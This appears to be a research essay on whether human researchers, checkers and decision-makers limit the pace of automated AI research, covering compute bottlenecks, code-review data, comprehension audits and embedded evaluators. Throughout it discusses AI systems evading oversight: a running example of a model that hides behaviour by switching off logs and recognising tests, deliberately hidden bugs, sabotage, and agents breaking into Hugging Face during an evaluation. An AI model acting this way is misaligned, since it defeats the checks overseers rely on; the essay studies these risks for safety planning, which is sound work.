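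In Greenblatt's example, waiting for people's answers holds up more research. An AI researcher that works 50 times as fast as a person could do 50 days of a person's work in the day it spends waiting for an answer. It could work on other tasks in the meantime, or continue with its best guess and discard the work if the guess was wrong. Either way, people would have more results to examine. A company in a hurry would be tempted to defer to the AI by letting it answer its own question.

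### Computing power can make both idle

People and AI systems often need the same thing before they can make progress, which is computing power for experiments. The bottleneck model extends easily to a third input. Let M be the amount of research, in researcher-equivalents, for which the company can run the necessary experiments:

R = min(A, kH, M)

The company with 500 people and a span of 50 could supervise 25,000 researcher-equivalents. If its chips support experiments for only 20,000, four-fifths of the AI labour and a fifth of the people's capacity to supervise are already idle, so doubling the people adds nothing. If the chips support 30,000, doubling the people adds 20% instead of 100%, because the chips can't support more experiments.

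Greenblatt considers this a leading reason why automating an AI company might barely speed up progress. AI researchers also need chips to run. He has guessed, very roughly, that a company with automated research might use a fifth of its computing power to run AI workers, three-fifths for experiments and a fifth for training. Moving chips from experiments to AI workers would leave more workers waiting for fewer experiments.

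Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how far labour can replace computing power in AI research. They used 27 company-years of data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages over that period, so they could estimate σ for these two inputs by comparing the price change with the change in computing power per employee.

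Whitfill and Wu got opposite answers from two ways of measuring computing power. When they counted the raw total, they estimated σ at 2.58, which means that labour can largely replace computing power, for instance by designing experiments more carefully. But leading models also grew enormously, and researchers may need to test ideas near the size of the model they hope to improve. When Whitfill and Wu instead counted how many experiments of that size a company could afford, they estimated σ at about zero, which would mean that more researchers, human or AI, achieve nothing without more large experiments.

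The data can't show which is right. Whitfill and Wu had to assume that research always used a third as much computing power as training, at every company and in every year. They also could not separate researchers from other employees. When they priced computing power differently in a robustness check, their estimate fell from 2.58, which implies substitutes, to 0.89, which implies complements. Cunningham and colleagues regard the question as open. They propose randomly giving teams different amounts of labour and computing power. They also suggest a much cheaper option, which is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the computing power, and with both. An organisation planning a reserve could put those questions to its own safety teams within a week.

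One more person might add more in safety research than elsewhere, since many safety projects need little computing power. Where the number of experiments limits progress, a reservist could still help by rejecting bad ones before they run. Directing research in this way takes more judgment than supervising it does when chips are cheap.

Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on what share of research budgets goes to running AI workers. They cite OpenAI's statement in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used for AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If that share began at 0.01%, it would still be only 1%, so we can't tell from the growth alone how much AI labour the company now has.

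### What economists say about the work that remains

Much of the economic research on partly automated jobs uses the O-ring model, in which one bad step can ruin the whole product, as the failure of an O-ring seal destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. The economist David Autor, quoted in *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022), says that making some steps cheaper or more reliable "increases the value of the remaining human links".

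Suppose, for example, that a research project has five steps, each done correctly 90% of the time, and fails if any step fails. It succeeds 59% of the time. Raising one person's step from 90% to 99% lifts that to 65%, a gain of about 6 percentage points. If AI does the other four steps correctly 99% of the time, the same improvement in the human step lifts success from 86% to 95%, a gain of almost 9 points. The person's care has become about 50% more valuable, even though their own task hasn't changed.

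*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) adds that workers have a fixed amount of time, so when a machine takes over some of their tasks, they can spend more time on the rest and do them better. Partial automation can therefore raise what people earn. In the example with the logging software, a researcher who no longer writes the training code can spend the afternoon reading the training data.

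This supports the multiplicative model, but for the quality of human work more than for the number of people, because ten careless checkers can't replace one careful one. It also means that the first surge can come from the company's existing staff. If AI takes over carrying out the research, many of the company's own researchers become free to check it, and H grows without a reserve. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of automation across the whole economy, also allows for people changing tasks. The faster they move to the tasks that AI can't yet do, the less those tasks hold back the rest. A reserve would matter mainly if the company had too few staff of its own, or if they could not switch to checking.

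Companies might also remove people from steps that people do better than AI. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models production as a sequence of steps that are all necessary, the strictest form of bottleneck. AI can carry out several neighbouring steps as an unbroken chain. The paper shows that the cheapest arrangement may give AI a step that a person would do better, because the step lies in the middle of a chain. Existing patterns of automation fit the model, since AI is more likely to do a step when it also does the steps on either side. A human check between two stages of automated research is in this position, so a company that only minimises its costs could drop the check even though it may be worth a lot for safety.

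### From bottleneck to addition

Whether people remain a bottleneck depends on how much AI still can't do. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, treats research as many tasks, some that AI can do and some that only people can. He rejects the purely additive model because it implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

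In his model, a formula like the general one above combines people and AI labour, and its weights shift towards AI as AI learns to do more tasks. Once AI can do a large enough share of the tasks, the formula becomes a simple sum of the two kinds of labour. In the running example, AI supplies 99.5% of all labour and the 500 people supply the other 0.5%. When the share of tasks that only people can do falls below 0.5%, the people have time to spare and go back to doing the same work as the AI.

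We can get a sense of how quickly this happens by putting the example's 500 people and 100,000 researcher-equivalents into Tadepalli's formula, with his central value of 0.61 for σ. If AI can do half of research tasks, doubling the number of people adds 94% to research output. If it can do 90%, doubling them adds 31%, and at 99% it adds less than 1%. So the bottleneck model could be right at first, and the additive model a few years later, when AI can do nearly all of the tasks.

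These percentages depend heavily on σ, for which Tadepalli considers anything from 0 to 0.83 possible. At 90% automation, that range puts the gain from doubling the people anywhere between 12% and 100%. The formula also gives the most research that each person can support if AI labour is unlimited, which works much like a supervision span:

(1 − share of tasks AI can do)^(−1/(1−σ))

At 90% automation, this comes to about 370 researcher-equivalents per person with the central value of σ, 10 at the bottom of the range, and several hundred thousand at the top. That range is too wide for the estimate to be used to size a reserve.

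Progress also grows more slowly than research output, because researchers working in parallel partly duplicate each other's work. Tadepalli allows for this with an exponent of 1 or less on research output. If the exponent were 0.5, chosen here only for illustration, even the best case, a doubling of output, would speed up progress by only 41%.

Tadepalli's estimates of how fast AI is improving support the view that the human bottleneck will not last. He estimates that with each doubling of cumulative research effort, the share of tasks only people can do shrinks by a factor of about 2.5. This raises the amount of AI labour that people can support about 11-fold, while the AI labour available from a fixed stock of chips only roughly doubles. The supply of AI labour would then fall increasingly short of what people could support, and a reserve that took several years to prepare might be ready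 only after the need had passed. His ranges are wide, but in 80% of his simulations the amount of AI labour people can support grows faster than the supply.

The timing of this change is less certain than its direction. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that AI does not yet raise research productivity enough for AI progress to keep accelerating without growing inputs of people and computing power. They roughly calculate that each extra point on Epoch AI's index of model capabilities would have to raise research productivity by 15%. Since early 2025, each point has raised it by at most about 9%, though they think the figure is rising. They also name AI agents' lack of "taste" as one reason a shortage of people could still limit progress.

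Tadepalli's measure of what AI can do may miss that kind of gap. He uses METR's time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. He assumes that AI can do every research task shorter than its horizon and none longer. But some of the tasks in question are very short. A ten-minute check-in might have rescued the agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues, yet by his measure AI has long been able to do ten-minute tasks.

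## Does checking AI research become the limit?

A person can easily give one agent a ten-minute check-in, but a company with tens of thousands of agents faces a dilemma that Cotra described to 80,000 Hours, in which it either slows the work down with checks or gives AI systems the power to take over. She wants companies to combine control, alignment and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) until people have good reason to rely on the systems' work.

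Cotra doesn't think a company can avoid the problem by having its AI systems work on something other than alignment. A system that wanted the option of threatening people with an engineered disease would have a reason to do bad work on biodefence, just as it would on alignment.

Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, suggests that people could evaluate AI work as it comes out and step in only when they find a problem, so the research wouldn't have to wait. In the logging example, the agents could move on to their next project while someone spent a week examining the claimed fix. If the fix turned out to be cosmetic, the company would lose whatever the agents had built on it. That might be acceptable if they had only run a few more experiments, but much less so if the faulty model had spent the week writing training data for its successor. This also works only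 if the person can recognise a bad fix after a week of looking.

### Is research easier to check than to do?

John Wentworth (2023) argues in *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* that outsourcing fails when the client doesn't understand the problem. People do often hire others for work they couldn't do themselves, and they can often tell whether the result is good. But Wentworth opens with a comedy sketch in which a client asks an expert for seven red lines, all perpendicular to each other, some in green ink. The expert can't draw them, and the client knows too little to see why.

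Wentworth expects people who hand alignment research to AI to be in the client's position. They may ask for the wrong thing, misread an answer, or reward a convincing answer over a correct one. They also won't realise anything has gone wrong, so they can't improve by trial and error.

In Wentworth's main example, somebody asks a language model whether people will be happy with the outcome of a plan it has proposed. A colleague looks inside the model and finds that it is only predicting what text would normally follow such a question. Their boss, relieved that the model isn't trying to deceive them, trusts the answer, even though it isn't a forecast of what the plan would do. Wentworth thinks at least 30% of the people who want to outsource alignment would spot this mistake, but he expects the mistakes made in practice to be subtler.

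Something similar could happen with the logging software. An interpretability tool might show no sign of concealment in any of the 5,000 clean runs, and a manager might take that as proof the fix worked. But the model left the logs on in those runs, so it had nothing to conceal. A checker who understood this would ask to run the tool during real work, when the model had some reason to turn the logs off.

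A reviewer of Wentworth's essay objected that it ignores the main reason for hope, that understanding an idea is easier than inventing it. If that were mostly false, someone who solved alignment couldn't convince anyone else. The reviewer thought a cautious company could get useful work from AI by taking one step at a time and thinking hard about each proposal, but that a reckless company would probably ask its AI for a plan and get a reckless one.

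*Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do* grants that grading research is easier for people than producing it, but warns that it might be only slightly easier. Its example is a 2021 debate over how suddenly AI would take off. Both sides made reasonable points, and onlookers stayed confused about who was right. An automated researcher could produce arguments of that quality every hour.

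I think the objection succeeds against the general claim that people can't check what they couldn't have done, but it is weaker for research where even experts can't agree on what a good answer looks like. Wentworth also concedes that partial understanding helps. Somebody who knows a bit more about how alignment can fail will catch a few more failures, even if they are far from expert. He therefore advises people who hope to outsource alignment to study it themselves, focusing on systems much smarter than people instead of tricks that work only on current models. A reserve trained mainly to run today's standard experiments would not have that knowledge.

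### Research with and without tests

Carlsmith thinks that whether checking AI research becomes the limit depends on how people judge the work. He calls some of it "number go up", because people only have to check whether a measurement improved. Much more of it resembles ordinary science, where people ask whether an experiment was well designed and whether the explanation fits the data. These questions are fuzzier, but scientists have a good record of settling them because they can run another experiment or check the mathematics. In conceptual research they can do neither, so they have to rely on thinking about it. Carlsmith puts philosophy and futurism in this group, and points out that they have produced much less agreement.

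The claimed fix for the logging problem raises all these kinds of question. Anyone can count the clean runs, and a good experimenter could investigate whether the model recognises tests. But no number of clean runs can show whether "leaves the logs on" was the right goal, or what it would mean for a model to have no tendency to hide things.

Mathematics shows how much checking time a good test can save. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model under the title *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many came with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. OpenAI warned that the results without such proofs could contain errors. If a specialist needed two days to check each manuscript by hand, all 722 would take one person about six working years. For a proof in Lean, the specialist mainly has to confirm that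 the formal statement means what the manuscript claims, which might take an hour. Someone still has to judge whether the result is interesting, but nobody has to search the proof for mistakes.

Most alignment research has no equivalent of Lean, and mistakes in it can do more harm. A commenter on *Can we safely automate alignment research* points out that a company can usually try again after a failed attempt to make AI more capable. Carlsmith similarly argues that a bug in a training run wastes time and money, but a mistake in the argument that a model is safe to release could be impossible to undo.

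People who are good at judging other people's research may be worse at judging AI research of the same quality. Carlsmith explains this by distinguishing between evaluating a result and evaluating whatever produced it. Someone reading a colleague's code can usually assume that the colleague was trying to make it work. A review that catches honest mistakes may miss a deliberately hidden bug, so it provides less assurance when the author's intentions are in doubt. In the logging example, the author of the fix may have the same habit that the fix was meant to remove.

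Carlsmith is nonetheless fairly optimistic, because he thinks AI can start with the alignment research that people can test, and that the results can be used to check everything else better. For instance, researchers could train a system on easy physics problems and test it on harder ones that they can still mark. If it does well, they have some reason to trust it on problems they can't mark. He warns that this fails if the system is deliberately misleading them, since it could behave well only on the problems they can mark.

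### What reviewers did when output doubled

The best data on what happens to the people who check work comes from ordinary software development. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed a mid-sized company that sells software to other businesses. In June 2025, its chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double the number of pull requests each engineer got merged in a month. A pull request is a set of code changes that a developer submits for review, and merging it adds the changes to the company's code. The study used records of 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026, along with logs of who used AI and how much.

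The company reached its target in the tenth month. The average active developer submitted 44.3 pull requests in April 2026, 2.09 times the monthly figure of 21.2 in early 2025. Some of that increase came from changes that affected the whole company. He and colleagues estimated that AI use itself multiplied output by about 1.5. They compared each developer's output before and after taking up AI with that of other developers at the company over the same months. By the end, the company labelled around 90% of pull requests as written by AI.

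Total volume grew more than output per developer, to 3.1 times its earlier level. The number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so the average reviewer had about twice as much to review.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review that included a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

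The median reviewer wrote comments on about three pull requests a month throughout. The number they approved without a word roughly doubled.

Given these shares and the growth in volume, the number of pull requests that received a human comment rose by about two-thirds, only slightly more than the number of reviewers, while the number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. Most of the extra pull requests per reviewer were approved without comment. The company's supervision span, k, had nominally doubled, but if a written comment is a fair sign of careful checking, the number of pull requests each person could review to the old standard had barely increased.

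A reviewer who approves a change without commenting may still have read it carefully, and the company's code did not obviously get worse. The share of pull requests that were merged fell from 91% to 85%. Reverts, which undo an earlier change, became slightly less common as a share of the total, and developers were no more likely to follow AI-written changes with bug fixes than with new features. Reviewers also did not approve AI-written code more readily than other code. Among pull requests of similar size by the same developer in the same month, those written by AI got about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging.

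These results are encouraging for AI review, but He and colleagues found only that quality did not drop suddenly. Counting reverts and quick fixes misses faults that take longer to appear and code that is hard to maintain. The merge rate is weak evidence of quality once reviewers have become more lenient. The company was an unusually favourable place to use AI, with unlimited budgets for it and a lot of new code.

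I would be cautious about applying the reassuring part to safety research. Somebody fixes a broken payment page because people complain, but a fix that teaches a model to recognise tests produces more clean test results, so nobody has a reason to revert it.

Public software projects show the same pressure on reviewers. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, studied more than 2,000 code repositories, most of them belonging to AI developers. People still reviewed about 80% of the pull requests with no detected AI use, the same share as in early 2024. But by June 2026, the number of review comments per thousand lines changed had fallen to 46% of its early-2024 level for that code, and to 36% for code with detected AI use. For accounts that used automation to submit hundreds of pull requests a quarter, the share with any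 human review fell below 30%.

It is less clear whether AI-written code takes more effort to review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-written code. He and colleagues found no difference. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests written by people and AI together closed without any explicit review. The same project could have both extra rounds of review and many unreviewed pull requests, if reviewers spend longer on the AI-written code they look at and never get to much of the rest.

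Faster coding also leads to a much smaller increase in finished software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads, as MIT Sloan reported in September 2026. The gap may come from time spent on review, testing or deciding what to ship, and some of the additional code may not have been worth releasing. Something after coding therefore limits output, but more reviewers would help only if review is the limit.

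### Reading everything, or reading a sample

AI agents could write far more than people could read. In *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, Lermen (2026) imagines 10,000 agents that each produce 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) a second, or nearly a trillion tokens a day in total. A thousand people reading full time at 250 words a minute would get through about 100 million words a day, averaged over the week. The agents' output would be about 10,000 times larger, and Lermen projects a ratio of about a million by 2030 if the number of agents grows in line with computing power.

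No reserve could close a gap of that size, but it doesn't have to be closed. Managers don't read everything their human staff write either, and most of what an agent writes is rough working that a checker can skip. A more useful measure is how much a checker must read to judge one result. At Lermen's reading speed, someone with a span of 50 could read about 2,400 words for each researcher-day of AI work. That would cover the day's write-up, but not the training data behind it.

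Sometimes people do need to read the raw record. In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in an attack that lasted three days. METR's outside investigation, published on 26 August, dealt with about 1,200 agents that had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. At one minute each, one person would need about 29 working weeks to read them all, and six people would need nearly five. Investigators of an attack also know that something went wrong and roughly when, which a person checking routine research does not. A company that wanted to be able to read its agents' records this closely every week would need a large permanent staff to do it, or AI that could reliably pick out the messages worth reading.

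Bodkin and colleagues propose sampling instead. In their "comprehension audits", independent experts pick a piece of AI research and ask the people responsible for it to explain, without help from AI, its design, its results and how it can fail. If those people don't understand the research, the company must pause any release that depends on it until they do. The proposal responds to a change already happening inside AI companies. Bodkin and colleagues quote OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

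If a fraction f of projects would fail an audit, and auditors pick n projects at random, the chance of finding at least one failure is:

1 − (1 − f)^n

If a quarter of projects would fail an audit, 17 audits give a 99% chance of finding at least one of them. If only 5% would fail, the same chance takes 90 audits, which is still manageable. At the suggested maximum of 90 minutes per meeting, 90 audits would take 135 hours of meetings, plus the time auditors need to study each project beforehand.

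Rare failures take many more audits to find. If one project in a thousand contained a serious fault, it would take about 4,600 audits to have a 99% chance of finding one. Auditors also miss failures. If they recognised only half of those they looked at, the second case would require about 180 audits instead of 90. Sampling is therefore a good way to discover that a research team has generally stopped understanding its work, which is what Bodkin and colleagues designed it for, but it is unlikely to find a single important act of sabotage unless something else points the auditors towards it.

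No company has tried these audits, and they would take up scarce people because auditors need about as much technical expertise as the staff they question and must first learn the company's systems, much as a new employee would. The audits might still improve checking on projects outside the sample. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions did more to verify information from an automated system.

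### Can AI do the checking?

On the view that AI labour will far exceed any human surge, AI systems will also do most of the checking, and people will only need to look at a small sample. This is already happening in software, as He and colleagues found, and it worked well enough in the study by Chen and colleagues, where one copy of Claude screened another's code for forbidden shortcuts. An AI reviewer doesn't get tired, and it can read all the training data in the logging example in a morning. A company could also have two systems argue for and against a result while a person judges the debate, or have them split a long argument into steps that a person can follow. Carlsmith lists both among the ways AI could extend human judgment.

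Carlsmith is unsure how far these methods can go. A large team of untrained online workers probably couldn't evaluate new research in string theory, even if AI split it into small tasks and debated the difficult points in front of them. Researchers checking the work of systems far beyond human ability might be just as unable to evaluate it. But his immediate goal is to check AI research that is about as good as the best human research, which he considers substantially easier.

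The more immediate worry is that the AI checker will miss the same errors as the AI author. If an AI checker catches 90 of 100 serious errors, a second AI checker that is equally good but has unrelated weaknesses would catch, on average, nine of the remaining ten. One with the same weaknesses as the first would catch none. A person who catches only half of all errors, but whose mistakes are unrelated to the AI's, would catch five on average. So a person who is much worse than AI at checking can still be more useful than another copy of the AI.

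There is good reason to expect AI authors and AI checkers to share weaknesses. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* warns that agents with the same training may make the same mistakes. It starts from a plan in which the company has already confirmed that its agents are not secretly pursuing their own goals, so the mistakes could persist even if the agents were honest. In the logging example, every test might contain an odd phrase that never appears in real work. If the AI author and the AI checker both learned from text full of such phrases, both might overlook it. A person reading twenty of the tests might or might not notice it.

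Adding a person to an AI checker doesn't necessarily improve the checking. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone, and the losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks. The combination did better than either alone when people were better than the AI, but adding a person made the result worse when the AI was better, presumably in part because people overruled the AI when it was right.

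Those experiments predate today's AI agents, and few of them resembled research. They also measured average accuracy, whereas a company may want a person involved because it doesn't yet know whether to trust the AI at all. But they suggest that it matters how a company combines its checkers. If a person can dismiss the AI's warnings, errors that the AI caught may get through. If either can block a result, each can catch errors the other misses, but there will be more false alarms. Suppose the person and the AI each wrongly object to 5% of sound results, independently. Together they would hold up almost 10% of sound results, and somebody would have to review those objections.

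Lermen warns that people tend to stop double-checking an automated process once its first few outputs have turned out to be right, and that repeated false alarms also make them complacent. People also need more than a correct warning to fix a misbehaving model. Relying on AI to check alignment research is circular, because reliable AI checkers are one of the things that research is supposed to produce.

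Bodkin and colleagues argue that AI review should not replace human understanding until somebody can make a strong case that it is safe. I think that standard is right for deciding whether to release a powerful model, but too strict to apply to every experiment. A company can test its AI checkers on planted errors. Chan and colleagues have proposed going further and telling an AI system to sabotage some experiments, to test whether the company's usual oversight detects it. If the checkers catch 98 of 100 planted errors of a certain kind, people can reasonably spend less time looking for that kind and more on errors that nobody has thought to plant. A few experts who know how research goes wrong are more useful for thinking of those errors than many people who can follow a checklist.

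### Where another checker would help

For research with a reliable score or a formal proof, better tools help more than additional people. Building a test that a model can't distinguish from real work improves the checking of every later attempt at the same problem, while rereading the old test's results improves the checking of those results at most. In her interview, Cotra similarly said that people can build setups that catch an AI system's "horrible mistakes" in software and manufacturing, but she thought that Open Philanthropy would need people to catch them when choosing grants.

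More checkers help most with experimental research that has no single score, provided they know the subject. An expert might need two days to examine a claimed fix properly, by reading some of the training data and running a disguised test or two. If agents produced 100 such fixes a week, the company would need 40 full-time experts. The checks are independent, so more people could do more of them at once, as the extra reviewers did at the company He and colleagues studied. An AI screen that correctly threw out three-quarters of the fixes would cut the number of experts to ten. A reserve of 30 might therefore be essential or redundant depending on how well the screen worked, which the company can test before crunch time by planting errors.

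The checkers would have to keep their skills in the meantime. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin in which developers who used AI to learn a new programming library ended up worse at understanding, reading and debugging the code. People at OpenAI often still step in to help agents, but this may not be enough practice, because a person can get a stuck agent working again without understanding what it is doing.

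For conceptual questions, neither more people nor the tools available now would help much. Forty experts might give several incompatible answers when asked whether a model that leaves its logs on has really stopped wanting to hide things, and an AI debate might make each answer sound more convincing. Years of research could narrow the disagreement, which is a reason to do that research before crunch time. During crunch time, the company might do better not to rely on the answer. It could keep the model away from any system where switching off the logs would do serious harm, and accept losing the work the model could have done there.

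## Which directing and deciding stays with people, and for how long?

Somebody has to decide whether keeping a useful model away from important systems is worth the lost work, just as somebody had to decide to spend a weekend of agents' time on the logging problem. AI may soon give better advice than people on both questions. Whether people keep making these decisions depends partly on how good AI becomes at directing research and partly on who has the right to decide.

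### Choosing, judging and stopping

Besides choosing problems, directing research means judging which results matter and stopping work that is not worth continuing. Suppose two weeks after the fix for the logging problem, another group of agents reports that the retrained model has begun leaving misleading comments in its code. The head of the research programme must decide whether this is a minor bug or the same tendency to hide things appearing elsewhere. If it is the same tendency, the fix has failed, and the head should stop any projects that build on it, even if their own results look good.

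AI will probably learn to direct and decide more slowly than it learned to code. Cotra told 80,000 Hours to expect AI to be much better at tasks where success shows up quickly. For example, it's hard to fake whether a program runs. People can also rate white papers, which trains an AI to write plans people like. Training an AI to run a year-long plan carried out by thousands of people and robots is much harder.

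A year-long plan takes as long as about 17,500 of the half-hour training runs in the study by Chen and colleagues, done one after another. A company could try several year-long plans at once, but not thousands. Even after a year, it may be unclear whether the person in charge chose well or was lucky. Decisions to stop a project give the worst feedback, because nobody finds out what the project would have discovered.

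People learn from the same slow feedback, so their advantage may not last. Companies could train AI on quicker substitutes, such as predicting the results of experiments that people have already run. Cotra also points out that, by definition, AI will be very good at AI research in crunch time, so people could use it to improve the skills that AI lacks, such as moral philosophy and biodefence. The same approach might work for research direction, although people would first need a way to tell good direction from bad.

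### Decisions that need a person's authority

Better advice from AI would not by itself give AI the right to decide. Courts and shareholders can hold directors responsible for what a company does, but they cannot hold a model responsible. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general said the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". The state held the company responsible, even though AI agents had carried out the attack.

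Agreements between companies need even more human involvement. Wiblin suggested to Cotra that AI companies could sign a contract to spend half their computing power on safety, so that none would fall behind the others. She thought this would probably conflict with antitrust law, and Wiblin replied that the government might have to make an exception. Even a legal requirement would be hard to enforce, because somebody would have to define safety research and ask every team leader what their team was doing. Cotra thinks enforcement would require regulators with deep technical knowledge, whom governments don't have.

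AI could draft such an agreement and do much of the inspection. But a company might not accept an inspection by a rival's AI, and two governments negotiating a treaty would have the same problem. Each side would probably want some of its own people to be able to examine the evidence.

A decision to slow AI down might also need public support. Cotra compares it to raising the alarm about COVID. She doubts that a government office of 10 or even 50 people could interpret the evidence quickly and confidently enough, and then get anyone to listen. She would rather companies published the evidence so that many experts could examine it. A well-known sceptic who changed his mind after looking at the data could be especially persuasive, and an organisation can't get that kind of help by renting more computing power.

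People can keep their formal authority after they have lost any real control. A chief executive who approves every release because an AI system recommends it would approve bad recommendations as readily as good ones. To have real control, the executive needs some independent reason to think the recommendation is right.

### A billion dollars and four layers of approval

Cotra's former employer, Open Philanthropy, shows how slowly an organisation can decide even when it has the money. At the time of her interview, a fairly junior employee usually found a grant and persuaded their manager, who then persuaded someone more senior, and approval might take two, three or sometimes four layers. In crunch time, the right decision might be to spend a billion dollars on one kind of research that AI could do especially well. Cotra said nobody would trust a junior employee with that choice, and she didn't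 know what process should replace the usual one.

Wiblin could imagine the foundation's leaders hesitating for a long time, because if they spent $10 billion on a false alarm, they would have nothing left for the real one.

The number of people needed depends on how many separate decisions the funder has to make. Suppose it divides its billion dollars into 1,000 grants of $1 million each. Cotra made about 50 grants in six weeks after FTX collapsed, so 20 people working at her pace could investigate all 1,000 in the same time. If one senior person spent ten minutes approving each grant, the approvals would take just over four 40-hour weeks. Forty investigators could finish in three weeks, but the approvals would still take just over four. To finish sooner, the funder would have to appoint a second approver or let investigators approve some grants themselves.

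More staff could test the claims behind a single billion-dollar commitment, but only a few people have the authority to make it. If it needed three layers of approval and each took two working days, approval would take six working days. That is a small part of a year-long crunch time, but 40% of the working days in a three-week one. Agreeing beforehand on who may spend how much, and on what evidence, would help more than hiring another investigator.

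AI might do the investigating too. Cotra describes an easy case in which her team of 45 has become equivalent to 1,000 people because AI does most of its work. The funder would then have plenty of labour, and its leaders would know from experience how useful AI was. She worries more about a case in which AI is excellent at mathematics or technical safety research but still poor at grantmaking. The leaders would have to commit a billion dollars to AI labour without having seen it do their own work well.

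### How many people does a decision need?

One argument against a reserve is that very few people make the important decisions, and reservists would not be among them, however many joined the company. A handful of executives and board members can hold a model back, and AI can brief them faster than any group of reservists could.

But those executives need a way to check the briefing. If an AI system wrote it, and the team that wants to release the model chose what to include, a sensible executive would want someone independent to look at the evidence. Companies already use evaluators in this way. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute described how evaluations can inform repeated rounds of testing and fixes before a company decides whether to release a model.

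The outside investigations so far give some idea of how many people this takes. Two METR employees and one researcher from another nonprofit investigated the attack on Hugging Face. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). That is at most 18 person-days on site. Reading the agents' 70,000 messages and files at one a minute would have taken about eight times as long. The team handed much of the analysis to AI agents, which it said had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Greenblatt, one of the three, said these agents' reports were often wrong, overconfident or missing important details.

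Very small teams can still find a lot when the task is narrow. One METR employee and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in the system OpenAI uses to catch misaligned behaviour by its models. METR reports that they found several new weaknesses.

Both companies have since promised a more permanent arrangement. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies with much the same access as employees. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, soon promised to do the same. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that Anthropic made an announcement on 15 October that six METR employees had received company hardware, office space and access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. They can publish their assessments without Anthropic's approval,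 apart from limited redactions. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* says METR is the only evaluator with this much access. Evaluators at the lowest of Anthropic's three access levels carry out narrow reviews and need the company's permission to publish.

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo is sending six people for four months to examine whether training gives models a reason to work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice if they did.

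The announced headcounts total 12 people, six from METR at Anthropic and six from Apollo at OpenAI. Anthropic has also appointed Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. If Faculty, Transluce, Goodfire and METR's team at OpenAI also had six people each, the total would be 36.

Six evaluators are probably too few. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," says Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects a team that size to spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents. Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks, but Krell points out that banks get larger teams, rotating staff and procedures developed over decades. He thinks the number of evaluators should grow as models become more capable.

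GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessment of at least three things: how a company monitors the agents it uses internally, what it allows them to do, and whether its models are aligned. Evaluators would publish detailed reports at least every three months. If each area needed a team of six at each company, covering the six companies that signed the White House's voluntary safety accord in September would take 108 evaluators. The team size is a guess, but even tripling it would bring the total to only 324.

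Companies may also stop evaluators from dividing their time. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, one proposal would protect trade secrets by preventing a person embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Under the arrangement described in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and can screen them for security problems and conflicts of interest. Some competent people will fail that screening, and others will be unavailable because they already work for a competitor.

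Money could bring in more people, but they might not be independent. Anthropic is paying for Accenture's work, and the two companies already run a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that a group of evaluators published an open letter opposing such ties. Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI apart from computing costs, equipment and workspace. Most evaluators are small nonprofits. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC in *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) that the field still needs a workable way to pay for itself.

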